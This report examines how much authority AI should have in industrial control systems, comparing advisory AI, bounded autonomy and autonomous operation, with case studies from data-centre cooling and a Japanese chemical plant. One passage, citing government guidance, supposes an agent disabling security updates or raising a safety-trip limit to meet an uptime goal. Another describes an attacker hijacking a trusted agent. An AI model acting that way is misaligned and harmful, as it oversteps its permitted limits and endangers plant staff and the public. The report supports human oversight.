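# Constrained Assistance and Autonomy for AI in Industrial Control Systems

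## How industrial plants are controlled and where AI enters

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as refinery valves, waterworks pumps or power station breakers. An industrial control system is the part of OT that keeps a physical process at its intended values. Industrial plants have used machine learning for years, mostly to monitor equipment and forecast faults. Engineers, vendors and governments now disagree about how much more AI should do. It could advise the people who run a plant, send its own commands within limits that conventional equipment enforces, or run the plant in both normal and abnormal conditions.

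### The control loop

The basic unit of industrial control is a loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command, which changes the process, and the sensor measures the result. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment by fixed logic. Engineers often nest these loops, so that one loop determines the setpoint of another. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

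In an example with invented figures, a stirred tank holds 20 tonnes of liquid in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Cooling water at 30 °C flows through a jacket around the tank. A thermometer is the sensor, a PLC is the controller, the cooling-water valve is the actuator, and the setpoint is 80 °C. When the liquid warms to 81 °C, the PLC opens the valve a little further. An operator watches the temperature on a screen, can change the setpoint, and hears an alarm at 88 °C. At 95 °C, a separate system trips the reactor (shuts it down automatically) by closing the feed valve and injecting a cold liquid to quench the reaction.

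The arithmetic of heat explains why the trip has to come where it does. Cooling grows in a straight line with temperature while heat production grows exponentially, as the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) explains in an issue on runaway reactions. A rule of thumb in HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, has the reaction rate doubling with every 10 °C. If the reaction gives off 500 kW at 80 °C, then at temperature T:

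- heat produced = 500 × 2^((T − 80)/10) kW
- heat removed = k × (T − 30) kW, where k depends on how far the cooling valve is open

With k at 10, the jacket removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it at 80 °C, but this balance is unstable. If the valve stuck in that position and the liquid reached 90 °C, the reaction would produce 1,000 kW, the jacket would remove only 600 kW, and the temperature would keep rising. The PLC prevents this by opening the valve. Suppose k is 25 with the valve wide open. At 90 °C the jacket can then remove 1,500 kW, more than the 1,000 kW the reaction produces, but at 100 °C it can remove only 1,750 kW while the reaction produces 2,000 kW. Heat production matches the maximum heat removal at about 97.5 °C. Above that temperature, no setting of the cooling valve will bring the temperature back down, whether a PLC, a person or an AI chooses it.

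Loss of cooling is the most common cause of thermal runaway, according to a European Commission bulletin that draws on 90 accidents. If the cooling in the example failed completely, and each kilogram of liquid took 2 kJ to warm by one degree, the temperature would rise by 0.75 °C a minute at first and then faster and faster. The alarm would sound after about eight minutes and the trip would act about four minutes later, so the operator would have about four minutes to find the fault and deal with it before losing the batch. Without a trip, the calculated temperature would become infinite at about 19 minutes. A real reaction would run out of material before then, but its heat may already have started a second reaction. A teaching module from the University of Michigan (2021) describes such a case at T2 Laboratories, a US chemical company. The reactor there was cooled by water evaporating in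 a jacket, and a side reaction that mattered only at high temperature gave off more heat, along with hydrogen.

Cooling a reactor too much can be dangerous. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers warns in *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* that a cold reaction slows down and lets unreacted material build up. When the temperature recovers, all of that material may react at once and overwhelm the cooling. An operator or program that lowers the temperature setpoint as a precaution could therefore cause a runaway reaction, and no high-temperature alarm would sound while the unreacted material was building up.

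The trip belongs to a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Designers traditionally kept these systems physically separate from ordinary control so that a failure in one could not disable the other. Some newer products let the two communicate, as NIST notes, though the safety system must still meet the same international standard. Trips are one of several protections, and HSE's *Reaction / Product testing* also lists emergency pressure relief, emergency cooling, chemicals that inhibit the reaction, and containment.

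### From field devices to business networks

A plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops, and layers of computers above them coordinate, record and plan. Engineers commonly sort these layers by the Purdue Model, which numbers them from 0 at the equipment to 5 at the company's business network. The table follows the examples of AI use in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries. We added the reactor column for illustration.

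| Purdue level | Typical equipment | In the reactor example | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, cooling-water valve | Little itself; the devices supply data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The PLC that holds 80 °C | Small pre-trained models detect local anomalies, balance loads or help to keep a known safe state |
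| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems and operator screens | The operator's display and the 88 °C alarm | Predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and archives of past readings | Years of recorded temperatures | Models forecast maintenance needs and recommend operating decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Orders, costs, schedules | Language models and agents help with workflow; other tools analyse plant and office data, for instance to detect intruders |

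The consequences of a wrong output depend on the level. A bad maintenance forecast at level 3 costs money or, if nobody notices the error, ruins a pump. A bad command at level 1 moves a valve within a second. Errors at higher levels can still do harm, because if someone enters the wrong temperature setpoint at level 2 or 3, it passes down to the PLC, which then holds the process at that temperature.

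### Three kinds of AI

Predictive models are the most common kind in the lower levels. They learn from past readings to estimate conditions that nobody has measured, such as deposits building up inside the reactor's cooling jacket, or to predict future events, such as a bearing failing within the month. Their output is a number or a warning.

Learned controllers and optimisers produce settings. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from a score which ones work. The chemical industry's established optimisation method is model predictive control, which repeatedly solves equations describing the plant to find the best next moves. For complicated processes, those equations can take too long to solve in real time. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes an attempt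 to approach the performance of model predictive control by using reinforcement learning to improve an operating recipe, and reports results from a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor. It also names two obstacles that recur across the field. Safety and quality limits in chemical plants are hard limits, and a program cannot gather large amounts of experience by experimenting on the real plant.

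Language-model agents are the newest type of AI in industrial control. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, plans steps and uses software tools to carry them out. *From Detection to Action* (2026) explains that these agents are attractive because they can organise a response without a large dataset for the task, while learned controllers need extensive training, simulation and validation before anyone can deploy them. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that react to events on a production line and issue commands in a fixed format through a digital twin, a software counterpart of the equipment. Additional training on control examples made the commands more accurate.

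According to CISA and its partners, language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5. Research prototypes use them much closer to the equipment, to work out how to recover from faults, which has so far been the operators' job. Ordinary control holds setpoints and the safety system shuts equipment down, but neither necessarily starts the spare pump when one fails, even if that is the best response. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model suggest such recoveries and that a separate program check each suggestion before it reaches the plant.

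*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested that arrangement on a simulated acetone plant with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions, which the agents could not bypass. Of the 20 fault scenarios, 18 ended in a plant stop when there was no agent. With three of the four small language models tested, agents whose actions passed through a checker cut the stops to between five and eight. The weakest model had 13 stops with no checker, seven with a checker built on fixed rules, and 15 when another language model did the checking. In four scenarios, all involving lost cooling in a condenser, the researchers found no single action that would have kept the plant running.

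The experiment compares the agents with a plant in which nobody intervenes, so it doesn't show how they would fare against a trained operator. A plant stop also usually means the safety system is working as intended, so what the agents saved was mostly production. At the benchmark's assumed prices, they avoided $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss. The experiment provides less evidence about whether they would make a dangerous plant safer.

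### Degrees of authority

The kind of AI does not settle how much authority it has. Suppose a program detects that the reactor's jacket is clogging and that the feed ought to come down by a tenth. Its owners could give it any of these roles:

- Monitoring: it displays the jacket's declining performance.
- Advice: it recommends the cut, and the operator makes it.
- Action after approval: it prepares the command and sends it once the operator agrees. This is the usual meaning of a human in the loop.
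- Action subject to veto: it announces that it will cut the feed in two minutes unless the operator stops it.
- Action alone: it cuts the feed and perhaps reports having done so.

Most such scales derive from the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out in their work on underwater robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action. From level 7 up it acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person afterwards.

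A single ladder of automation levels can't show that a machine does much of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The reactor's alarm measures the temperature and compares it with 88 °C, then leaves the choice and the action to the operator. The trip does all four. An advisory AI, which cannot send commands to equipment, has no part in the fourth stage, but it may do nearly all of the first three, leaving an operator who accepts every recommendation with little to do except carry out the actions.

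### Automation that people can check

For decades, industrial plants have let machines act without human approval while keeping people to oversee them. A reactor's programmable logic controller (PLC) adjusts the cooling valve all day, and the safety trip acts automatically because waiting for approval would delay it. *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Margetts, 1987) described the growing use of PLCs in chemical plants for monitoring, alarms and trips. Some of this automation exists because, as NIST's guide notes, humans may be unable to match the speed and regularity that some processes demand. The same guide calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations.

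The arrangement was acceptable because engineers could check the logic. If the trip reads three thermometers and acts when any two exceed 95 °C, a technician can test all eight combinations of readings above and below the limit. The PLC's temperature loop has a handful of tuning constants, and engineers can use control theory to predict how it will respond to a disturbance. A learned controller that reads 20 signals, each with 100 distinguishable values, has 10^40 possible input combinations. Nobody has written down what it should do in each, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Language models are even harder to check because their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same alarm may produce different answers.

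Freezing a model after training stops it from changing but does not make it easier to check, and its accuracy can still decay when the plant around it changes. Fixed logic can also be wrong. If an engineer entered 105 °C as the limit by mistake, the trip could pass a test of all eight combinations of votes and still act too late. But fixed logic is much easier to check, because a second engineer can read it and find the error, and there is no comparable way to read a neural network. Plants already rely on a good deal of automation, so the dispute is over giving authority to learned systems whose behaviour is hard to verify.

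Supporters of advisory AI want AI to read data and make recommendations while people keep the power to act. This position is the closest to the 2025 joint government guidance. Supporters of bounded autonomy would let AI send commands without human approval, within limits enforced by a separate conventional system. Supporters of autonomous operation want AI to handle normal and abnormal conditions without a person deciding each action.

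## The case for AI that advises and people who act

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published guidance that gives this view its main official backing. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. They ask operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they hold humans responsible for functional safety, which means preventing the equipment from harming people or property.

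Supporters of advisory AI worry about what happens when a model is wrong. A language model can invent a plausible reading or explanation, and a predictive model can lose accuracy when the process changes. Engineers may be unable to trace the error afterwards, and the agencies consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for plants. When the AI only advises, a person can check a second thermometer before any equipment moves. If the AI acts on its own, the problem can escalate before the operators know about it. Since nobody can test a learned model as thoroughly as a technician tests a safety trip, supporters want a trained person with independent instruments between the model and the equipment.

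The guidance is voluntary and permits active AI. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies ask for safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points at which a person must intervene. In its summary, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions", which leaves each plant to decide which decisions are critical. A company with good safeguards could therefore cite the guidance in favour of bounded autonomy. But the agencies start by assuming that people decide, and they expect anyone who wants AI in a plant to show first that an established technology would not do the job.

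Advice on AI agents has become stricter since then. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five other agencies, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. It is mainly about office IT but also addresses operators of critical infrastructure. In one of its examples, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. An agent told to avoid plant stops could similarly decide to raise a trip limit. If it can only recommend the change, an engineer has a chance to refuse.

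The May guidance, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, also calls for human approval of actions "where the cost of error is high". In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Those practices are not specific to industrial control.

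### How data gets out and advice gets in

The agencies' recommendations add up to an architecture. In the reactor example, where the cooling jacket is slowly clogging, it would work like this:

1. Computers in the plant network send copies of the temperature, flow and valve readings to a separate server. The plant's side starts every transfer, so the AI needs no standing connection into the plant. Engineers call this a push-based architecture.
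2. Data bound for the business network crosses a one-way link and waits in a staging area that staff can audit. The strictest kind of link is a data diode, such as an optical fibre with a light source at the plant's end and only a detector at the other, so that no signal can come back.
3. The model compares the new readings with old ones, estimates how much cooling the jacket has lost, and recommends cutting the feed by a tenth.
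4. The recommendation enters the plant's existing change-management process, just as an engineer's proposal would. Someone checks it against other evidence, someone with authority approves it, and an operator enters the new feed rate.
5. The system logs the model's inputs and outputs, with times, under an identity that no person or other machine shares.
6. If the model's performance falls below a threshold that the operators chose beforehand, they stop using it and rely on conventional automation or manual control.

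The last step, switching the model off, is much easier if the model only advises. The PLC has been holding the reactor at 80 °C, so the operators lose only the model's recommendations. If the model had been moving the valve, something else would have to take over while the process was running.

One-way transfer through a diode protects the plant better than push-based transfer because a diode has no return path. A push connection over an ordinary network usually carries acknowledgements back into the plant, so its safety depends on a correctly configured firewall. The AI's separate identity in the logs helps investigators find out which changes began with it, but does not show whether an attacker was controlling it. In an example from the May 2026 guidance, an attacker takes over a trusted purchasing agent and approves payments through it, and the logs look legitimate because the agent was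 allowed to make payments.

Sending data out also creates a new target. CISA and its partners warn that a central collection of operating data could help attackers plan more precise damage. A one-way link also does not prevent a person in the plant from acting on a bad recommendation, so advice can influence the process even when the AI cannot send commands.

### A checked path back

Retyping recommendations is slow, and eventually a plant's owner will want to automate it. The process industry has a way to do this, NAMUR Open Architecture, named after a Germany-based association of companies that use process automation. NAMUR's *NE 175 is newly published* (2020) describes a second data channel alongside the existing control system. Because the channel doesn't affect that system, it suits old plants as well as new ones. A "diode" lets data out, and anything that comes back has to pass a "verification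 of request", which became a separate recommendation, NE 178, in March 2025, according to NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures*.

Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, worked from the draft of NE 178 and demonstrated it with a water tank. An outside program could make only two requests, to open or to close the valve that lets water in. Each request then went through a series of checks:

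- Authentication and authorisation: is the sender known, and may it make this request?
- Verification: does the request satisfy true-or-false rules that the plant's owner wrote?
- Mapping: which valve does "stop the water" refer to?
- Acceptance: is the plant in a fit state, with any staff who need to be there?
- Mapping verification: is the resulting command relevant and possible? If a request involves several changes and one of them fails, the system rejects them all.

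An added rule allows the inlet valve to close only when the tank level is above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. With limits of 20 cm and 80 cm, the system would let the valve close at 65 cm but not at 45 cm. The system records every request and reply with a timestamp, and it tells the sender what happened without revealing how the plant works.

None of these checks has to involve a person. Under the draft, designers should automate the acceptance step, and Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes the final version as returning recommendations "in a highly automated manner". NAMUR has also published an interface, NE 194, that lets outside optimisers work with a control system, subject to validity checks and configurable limits. Verification of request is a form of advisory AI if an operator handles the acceptance step,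 and bounded autonomy if that step is automated. A plant could move from one to the other by changing its software settings, so owners who want a firm guarantee that AI will only advise have a reason to build no return path.

### The generator example

CISA and its partners show how an operator might weigh a use of AI by describing a fictional company that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator. The company wants 30 days' warning, 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. It needs past sensor readings and maintenance records. It requires that data collection never use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, and that false alarms be rare and come with enough context to act on.

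Suppose the generator is out of service for 200 hours a year at a cost of $2,000 an hour, and its maintenance costs $400,000. Meeting the first two savings targets would avoid 50 hours of downtime, worth $100,000, and save $60,000 on maintenance. Requiring human approval would barely reduce these savings, because a manager who spent two days reading the warning, sending a technician and booking the repair would still have 28 days left. The example favours advisory AI because the decision is slow, whereas the operator of the reactor with failed cooling had about four minutes.

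Cutting downtime by a quarter looks unlikely to raise overall equipment effectiveness by the targeted 10%. This measure multiplies the share of time a machine is available by its speed and by the share of its output that is good. With 200 hours of downtime a year, the cut raises availability from 97.7% to 98.3%, an improvement of only 0.6%. It could deliver the whole 10% only if the generator had been out of service for about 29% of the year. The target percentages are goals for an invented company, so they are not evidence of what predictive maintenance achieves in practice.

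The agencies warn that a faulty prediction could lead the company to replace equipment too early. This can happen even with a fairly good model, because most generators are healthy most of the time. Suppose a company checks 50 generators every month, and 12 of the year's 600 checks involve a real developing fault. A model that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of healthy machines would produce about 11 correct warnings and 29 false ones. If a technician measures the vibration before anyone orders parts, the false warnings lead to 29 unnecessary visits, whereas if a program ordered the replacements by itself, the company would throw away 29 sets of sound parts. The agencies therefore ask operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults, and to train staff to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses.

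The model in this example would also miss about one fault a year. The ordinary protection would still trip the generator, as it does now. Routine inspections might find the fault first, but only if the company keeps them up, and the agencies list overreliance on AI and the loss of manual skills among their concerns.

### Why engineers distrust active tools

OT engineers had trouble with software that touched their equipment long before anyone proposed connecting a language model to it. A common example is the ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to see which devices answer. It rarely causes problems for office computers. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes three incidents on control networks. During one ping sweep, a 9-foot robotic arm on standby swung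 round by about 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. Another sweep, meant only to make an inventory, froze a system that controlled integrated circuit production and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third case, consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

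Duggan explains that controllers stay in service far longer than office computers, so their processors are often generations out of date and easy to overload. Their networks are also slow. Because their software does a few jobs repeatedly, programming errors can go unnoticed for years until a scanner sends something unusual. Duggan therefore recommends methods that put no traffic on the working network, such as reading the address tables in network switches, tracing cables by hand, listening passively, or scanning a duplicate system.

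NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) repeats the three cases and adds others in which routine computing work disrupted equipment. In 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant had to shut down a reactor after unresponsive PLCs caused two water pumps to fail. The backup PLC was on the same network, and later tests showed that the devices crashed under heavy traffic. In 2008, a software update on one computer at the Hatch nuclear plant reset data in the control system. The safety systems interpreted the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the plant down for 48 hours. At NASA, a security patch and reboot stopped a large engineering oven, which led to a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also interfered with the alarm, and nobody discovered the fire for 3.5 hours.

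The scan incidents are old anecdotes without named sites, and NIST took them from the Sandia report, so its guide is not independent confirmation. None involved AI, but they show that a harmless-looking message can unexpectedly move a machine or stop a plant. A language-model agent that queries devices to diagnose a fault sends the same kind of traffic, and the May 2026 guidance warns that agents may combine tools in sequences that nobody anticipated. An AI that receives only copies of the data cannot disturb equipment in this way. The incidents are weaker evidence against a learned controller that can adjust a single setpoint through one well-tested channel, since its task would not require exploring the network.

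### Monitoring before AI

Advisory AI depends on good data about the plant, and many plants collect too little. Robert M. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for OT. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that companies are moving AI into the control loop faster than they are learning to monitor what happens there. Some are exploring agents for solar farms, wind farms, battery sites and mines. According to Lee, pressure from boards and investors is shortening testing and reducing scrutiny of new vendors.

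Lee's main concern is finding out what caused a malfunction or an attack. Engineers need records from the plant's own network to do this, but many companies monitor only their office IT, or almost nothing. If an AI has also been making decisions, investigators have one more possible cause to consider and no better evidence for ruling it out. NIST similarly warns that without enough data, it may be impossible to determine what caused an incident.

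Lee also describes a commercial danger. If the AI market falls sharply, a vendor or its data could suddenly disappear, and a plant that depended on them would need another way to operate. Lee advises companies to list everything that depends on AI, ask vendors for continuity commitments, and keep the ability to operate without AI.

Lee says attackers are already a danger. One group spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure, and another attacked Polish renewable energy systems in December 2025. Lee reports that companies with comprehensive OT monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. The figures come from Dragos, which profits when companies buy monitoring. Companies that invest in monitoring probably also have better staff and backups, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference. The argument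 about finding causes doesn't depend on those figures, and it applies even more strongly to AI that acts. Lee wants the work done in a particular order and isn't calling for a permanent ban on AI control.

### The benefit forgone

Limiting AI to advice gives up the benefits of letting it act, and the loss is greatest where those benefits come from many small adjustments. A program that changes a setpoint every five minutes makes 288 changes a day. If an operator spends 30 seconds on each, one setpoint takes 2.4 hours a day and ten setpoints take 24 hours. The plant must either accept fewer adjustments or have people approve changes they have barely read. Delays also cost money when equipment fails, because a plant may stop before anyone approves a recovery like those in the *OperAItor* simulation.

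Supporters of advisory AI reply that much of its value doesn't require giving it control. The German industry association ZVEI (2021) reports that Bayer uses NAMUR Open Architecture to collect data on the condition of more than 4,000 measuring points. ZVEI, which promotes the architecture, estimates potential savings of at least €100,000. These savings come from knowing which instruments need repair, and technicians still do the repairs. For continuous adjustment, plants already have model predictive control, whose equations engineers can inspect. On this view, keeping AI advisory forgoes only the improvement a learned controller would offer over a conventional one.

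They also argue that the possible losses are much larger than the gains. Suppose that letting AI act would earn a plant $200,000 a year more than taking its advice, and that a serious accident would cost $100 million. The gain would disappear if AI control raised the yearly chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points, or one extra accident in 500 years. No plant could detect such a small increase from its own record. A company that waits can still give the AI more authority later, but it can't undo an explosion. The May 2026 guidance similarly advises organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

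The same calculation can favour autonomy. If AI control lowered the yearly chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points, requiring people to act would cost the plant $400,000 a year, half of it in expected accident losses. The argument for caution therefore depends on judging that today's AI is more likely to add danger than remove it. Supporters of advisory AI think those who want to hand over control should have to prove otherwise.

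A practical weakness of their position is that it relies on operators who may lack practice at manual control. CISA and its partners expect human oversight to keep operators in practice for emergencies, but many plants already depend heavily on automation. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. *The Missing Pillar* calls for US policy on AI security to make resilience a central aim. It cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, as The IT Nerd reported in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). For most of the others, manual control is at best a partial or short-lived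 substitute, so a plant that adopts AI needs to keep its conventional automation working beneath it. The figure is also a reason to doubt how well operators could judge an AI's advice about a process they seldom run themselves.

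## The case for AI that acts within fixed limits

Supporters of bounded autonomy agree that nobody can fully test a learned model, so they propose limiting its commands and testing those limits instead. They also want a conventional system ready to take over if the AI fails.

In the reactor example, engineers could let an AI move the temperature setpoint anywhere between 78 °C and 82 °C, by at most half a degree every five minutes. The PLC would reject any other command and return the setpoint to 80 °C if the AI stopped responding. The AI would have no access to the 95 °C trip. At 82 °C the reaction gives off about 574 kW and the jacket can remove up to 1,300 kW, so cooling is ample even at the highest permitted setpoint. At 78 °C the reaction runs about 13% slower, and engineers would have to check how much unreacted material could build up. Both checks are far easier than testing the AI.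 But the argument depends on engineers choosing limits that keep the process safe, which gets harder as the AI controls more settings at once.

Much of the evidence for this position comes from Google's work on cooling and from a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant.

### From advice to control at Google

Computers in a data centre turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, cooling towers and chillers (machines that cool water) must remove. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators vetted the recommendations before carrying them out. Google reported cutting cooling energy by up to 40%, a figure that is still the industry's best-known benchmark, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026). *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts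 that other researchers later criticised the claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

Two years later, the system began to control the cooling directly in several data centres. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators had prompted the change. They had learned from the system's recommendations, for instance that spreading the load across more equipment saved energy. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

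Every five minutes, the new system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded low-confidence options and any that broke the operators' safety limits. It then sent the best remaining option to the data centre, where the local control system checked the commands against its own limits before acting on them. This second check could catch errors in the cloud software.

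Google also prepared for AI failures. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, gradually so as not to jolt the equipment. Operators could switch back from AI control to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

With these precautions, Google deliberately confined the AI to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but the AI could not change the limits itself.

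Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. They compared the AI's performance with the data centres' own past performance, which makes it hard to separate the AI's contribution from changes in weather or equipment. One operator described how the AI had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water, so weather did affect the results.

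### Alternating days at two buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Working with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, they adapted Google's method to two sites. One was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

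At each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months, so both ran under similar weather and weekly patterns of use. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover, sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only under matching conditions. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex.

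Trane had tuned its own controller before the trials, so the AI might save more at an ordinary building. But the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment ran near its capacity and left the AI fewer choices. The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they don't show the savings over a whole year. The savings were well below Google's 30%, but the sites are too different to conclude that Google's figure was wrong.

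The learned controller chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of pumps running. It worked like this (the temperatures in step 3 are invented):

1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 rules about the settings themselves, such as a maximum for a chiller's temperature setpoint.
2. Ten neural networks predicted what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes. The more they disagreed, the more uncertain the controller considered the prediction.
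3. It removed combinations that might break any of 24 limits on measured conditions. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C). A combination predicted to reach 44.5 °F, with an uncertainty of 0.3, would pass because the sum is 44.8. One predicted to reach 44.2 °F with an uncertainty of 1.0 would fail.
4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. About one time in 20 it tried a promising but less certain combination in order to learn from the result.

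At 288 decisions a day, the last step means about 14 small experiments a day on a working plant. An owner could hardly allow that without limits on what the controller may try.

The AI controller could guarantee that it obeyed the 59 rules, because it only had to check its own commands. Staying within the 24 limits on measured conditions also depended on the weather and on the AI's own predictions, so it could not guarantee that, but it kept within them about as often as Trane's controller did. Trane's building management system ran further safety checks and could alter a command before it reached the equipment. If the AI broke a limit by more than the permitted amount, or found no permitted action, Trane's rules took over, and a person had to flip a switch before the AI could resume.

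The limits were hard to write. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to express every constraint as a formula. Some of the resulting rules conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that Trane's controller took routinely, so the team had to relax them.

At first, the model had a more basic flaw. Trane's controller rarely varied many of its settings, so a model trained on its records learned to predict energy use without using them. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this. The researchers found it by testing whether the prediction changed sensibly when they changed one setting, such as the number of chillers running. They narrowed the model's inputs and trained it only on data from the days when the AI was in control. They also left the number of chillers to hand-written rules, because a chiller could not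 switch on and off more than once in two hours and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked, so a company that wants similar savings should expect a lot of engineering at each site.

### AI cooling since the trials

It is unclear how widely Google uses the 2018 system today. Google's web page *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09 for 2025 but does not mention AI control of cooling. PUE is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At 1.09, everything else uses 9 units of energy for every 100 the computers use. Even if all 9 went to cooling, cutting cooling energy by a further 30% would reduce the site's total consumption by only about 2.5%.

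*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the Trane trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's own system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe the two algorithms as similar at their core. For an owner deciding whether to allow direct control, whether the system counts as reinforcement learning matters less than the fact that it acted on a neural network's predictions.

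Other companies have taken up the idea. Jim Gao, who helped to announce Google's system, co-founded Phaidra in 2019 to sell AI control for large facilities, according to the company's *Built on operational expertise*. The data-centre operator Equinix has installed adaptive AI controls at several sites and is considering more. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports a saving of 900 MWh a year at one site in Frankfurt, an average of about 100 kW.

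Published savings vary widely. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14% to 21% at a working data centre in 2025. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load for a site in the tropics, and describes this kind of learned control as still in its early stages in large working data centres. The Uptime Institute warns that the industry's figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could save.

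### A distillation column in Japan

The Japanese case comes from a synthetic-rubber business in Yokkaichi that belonged to JSR until 2022 and is now ENEOS Materials. It uses a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points, to purify butadiene, a flammable raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could suddenly cool the column and upset this balance, and conventional automatic control had not managed the task.

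ENEOS Materials chose the column for that reason. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager there, said at a 2026 conference that the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied a reinforcement-learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

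Engineers trained the controller on a simulator of the plant. They checked its behaviour against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live readings. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The AI began moving the valves itself only after those six months. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for testing AI control of liquid-cooled supercomputers, proposes a similar period of "shadow mode", in which an AI computes commands from live data and the plant records them without carrying them out.

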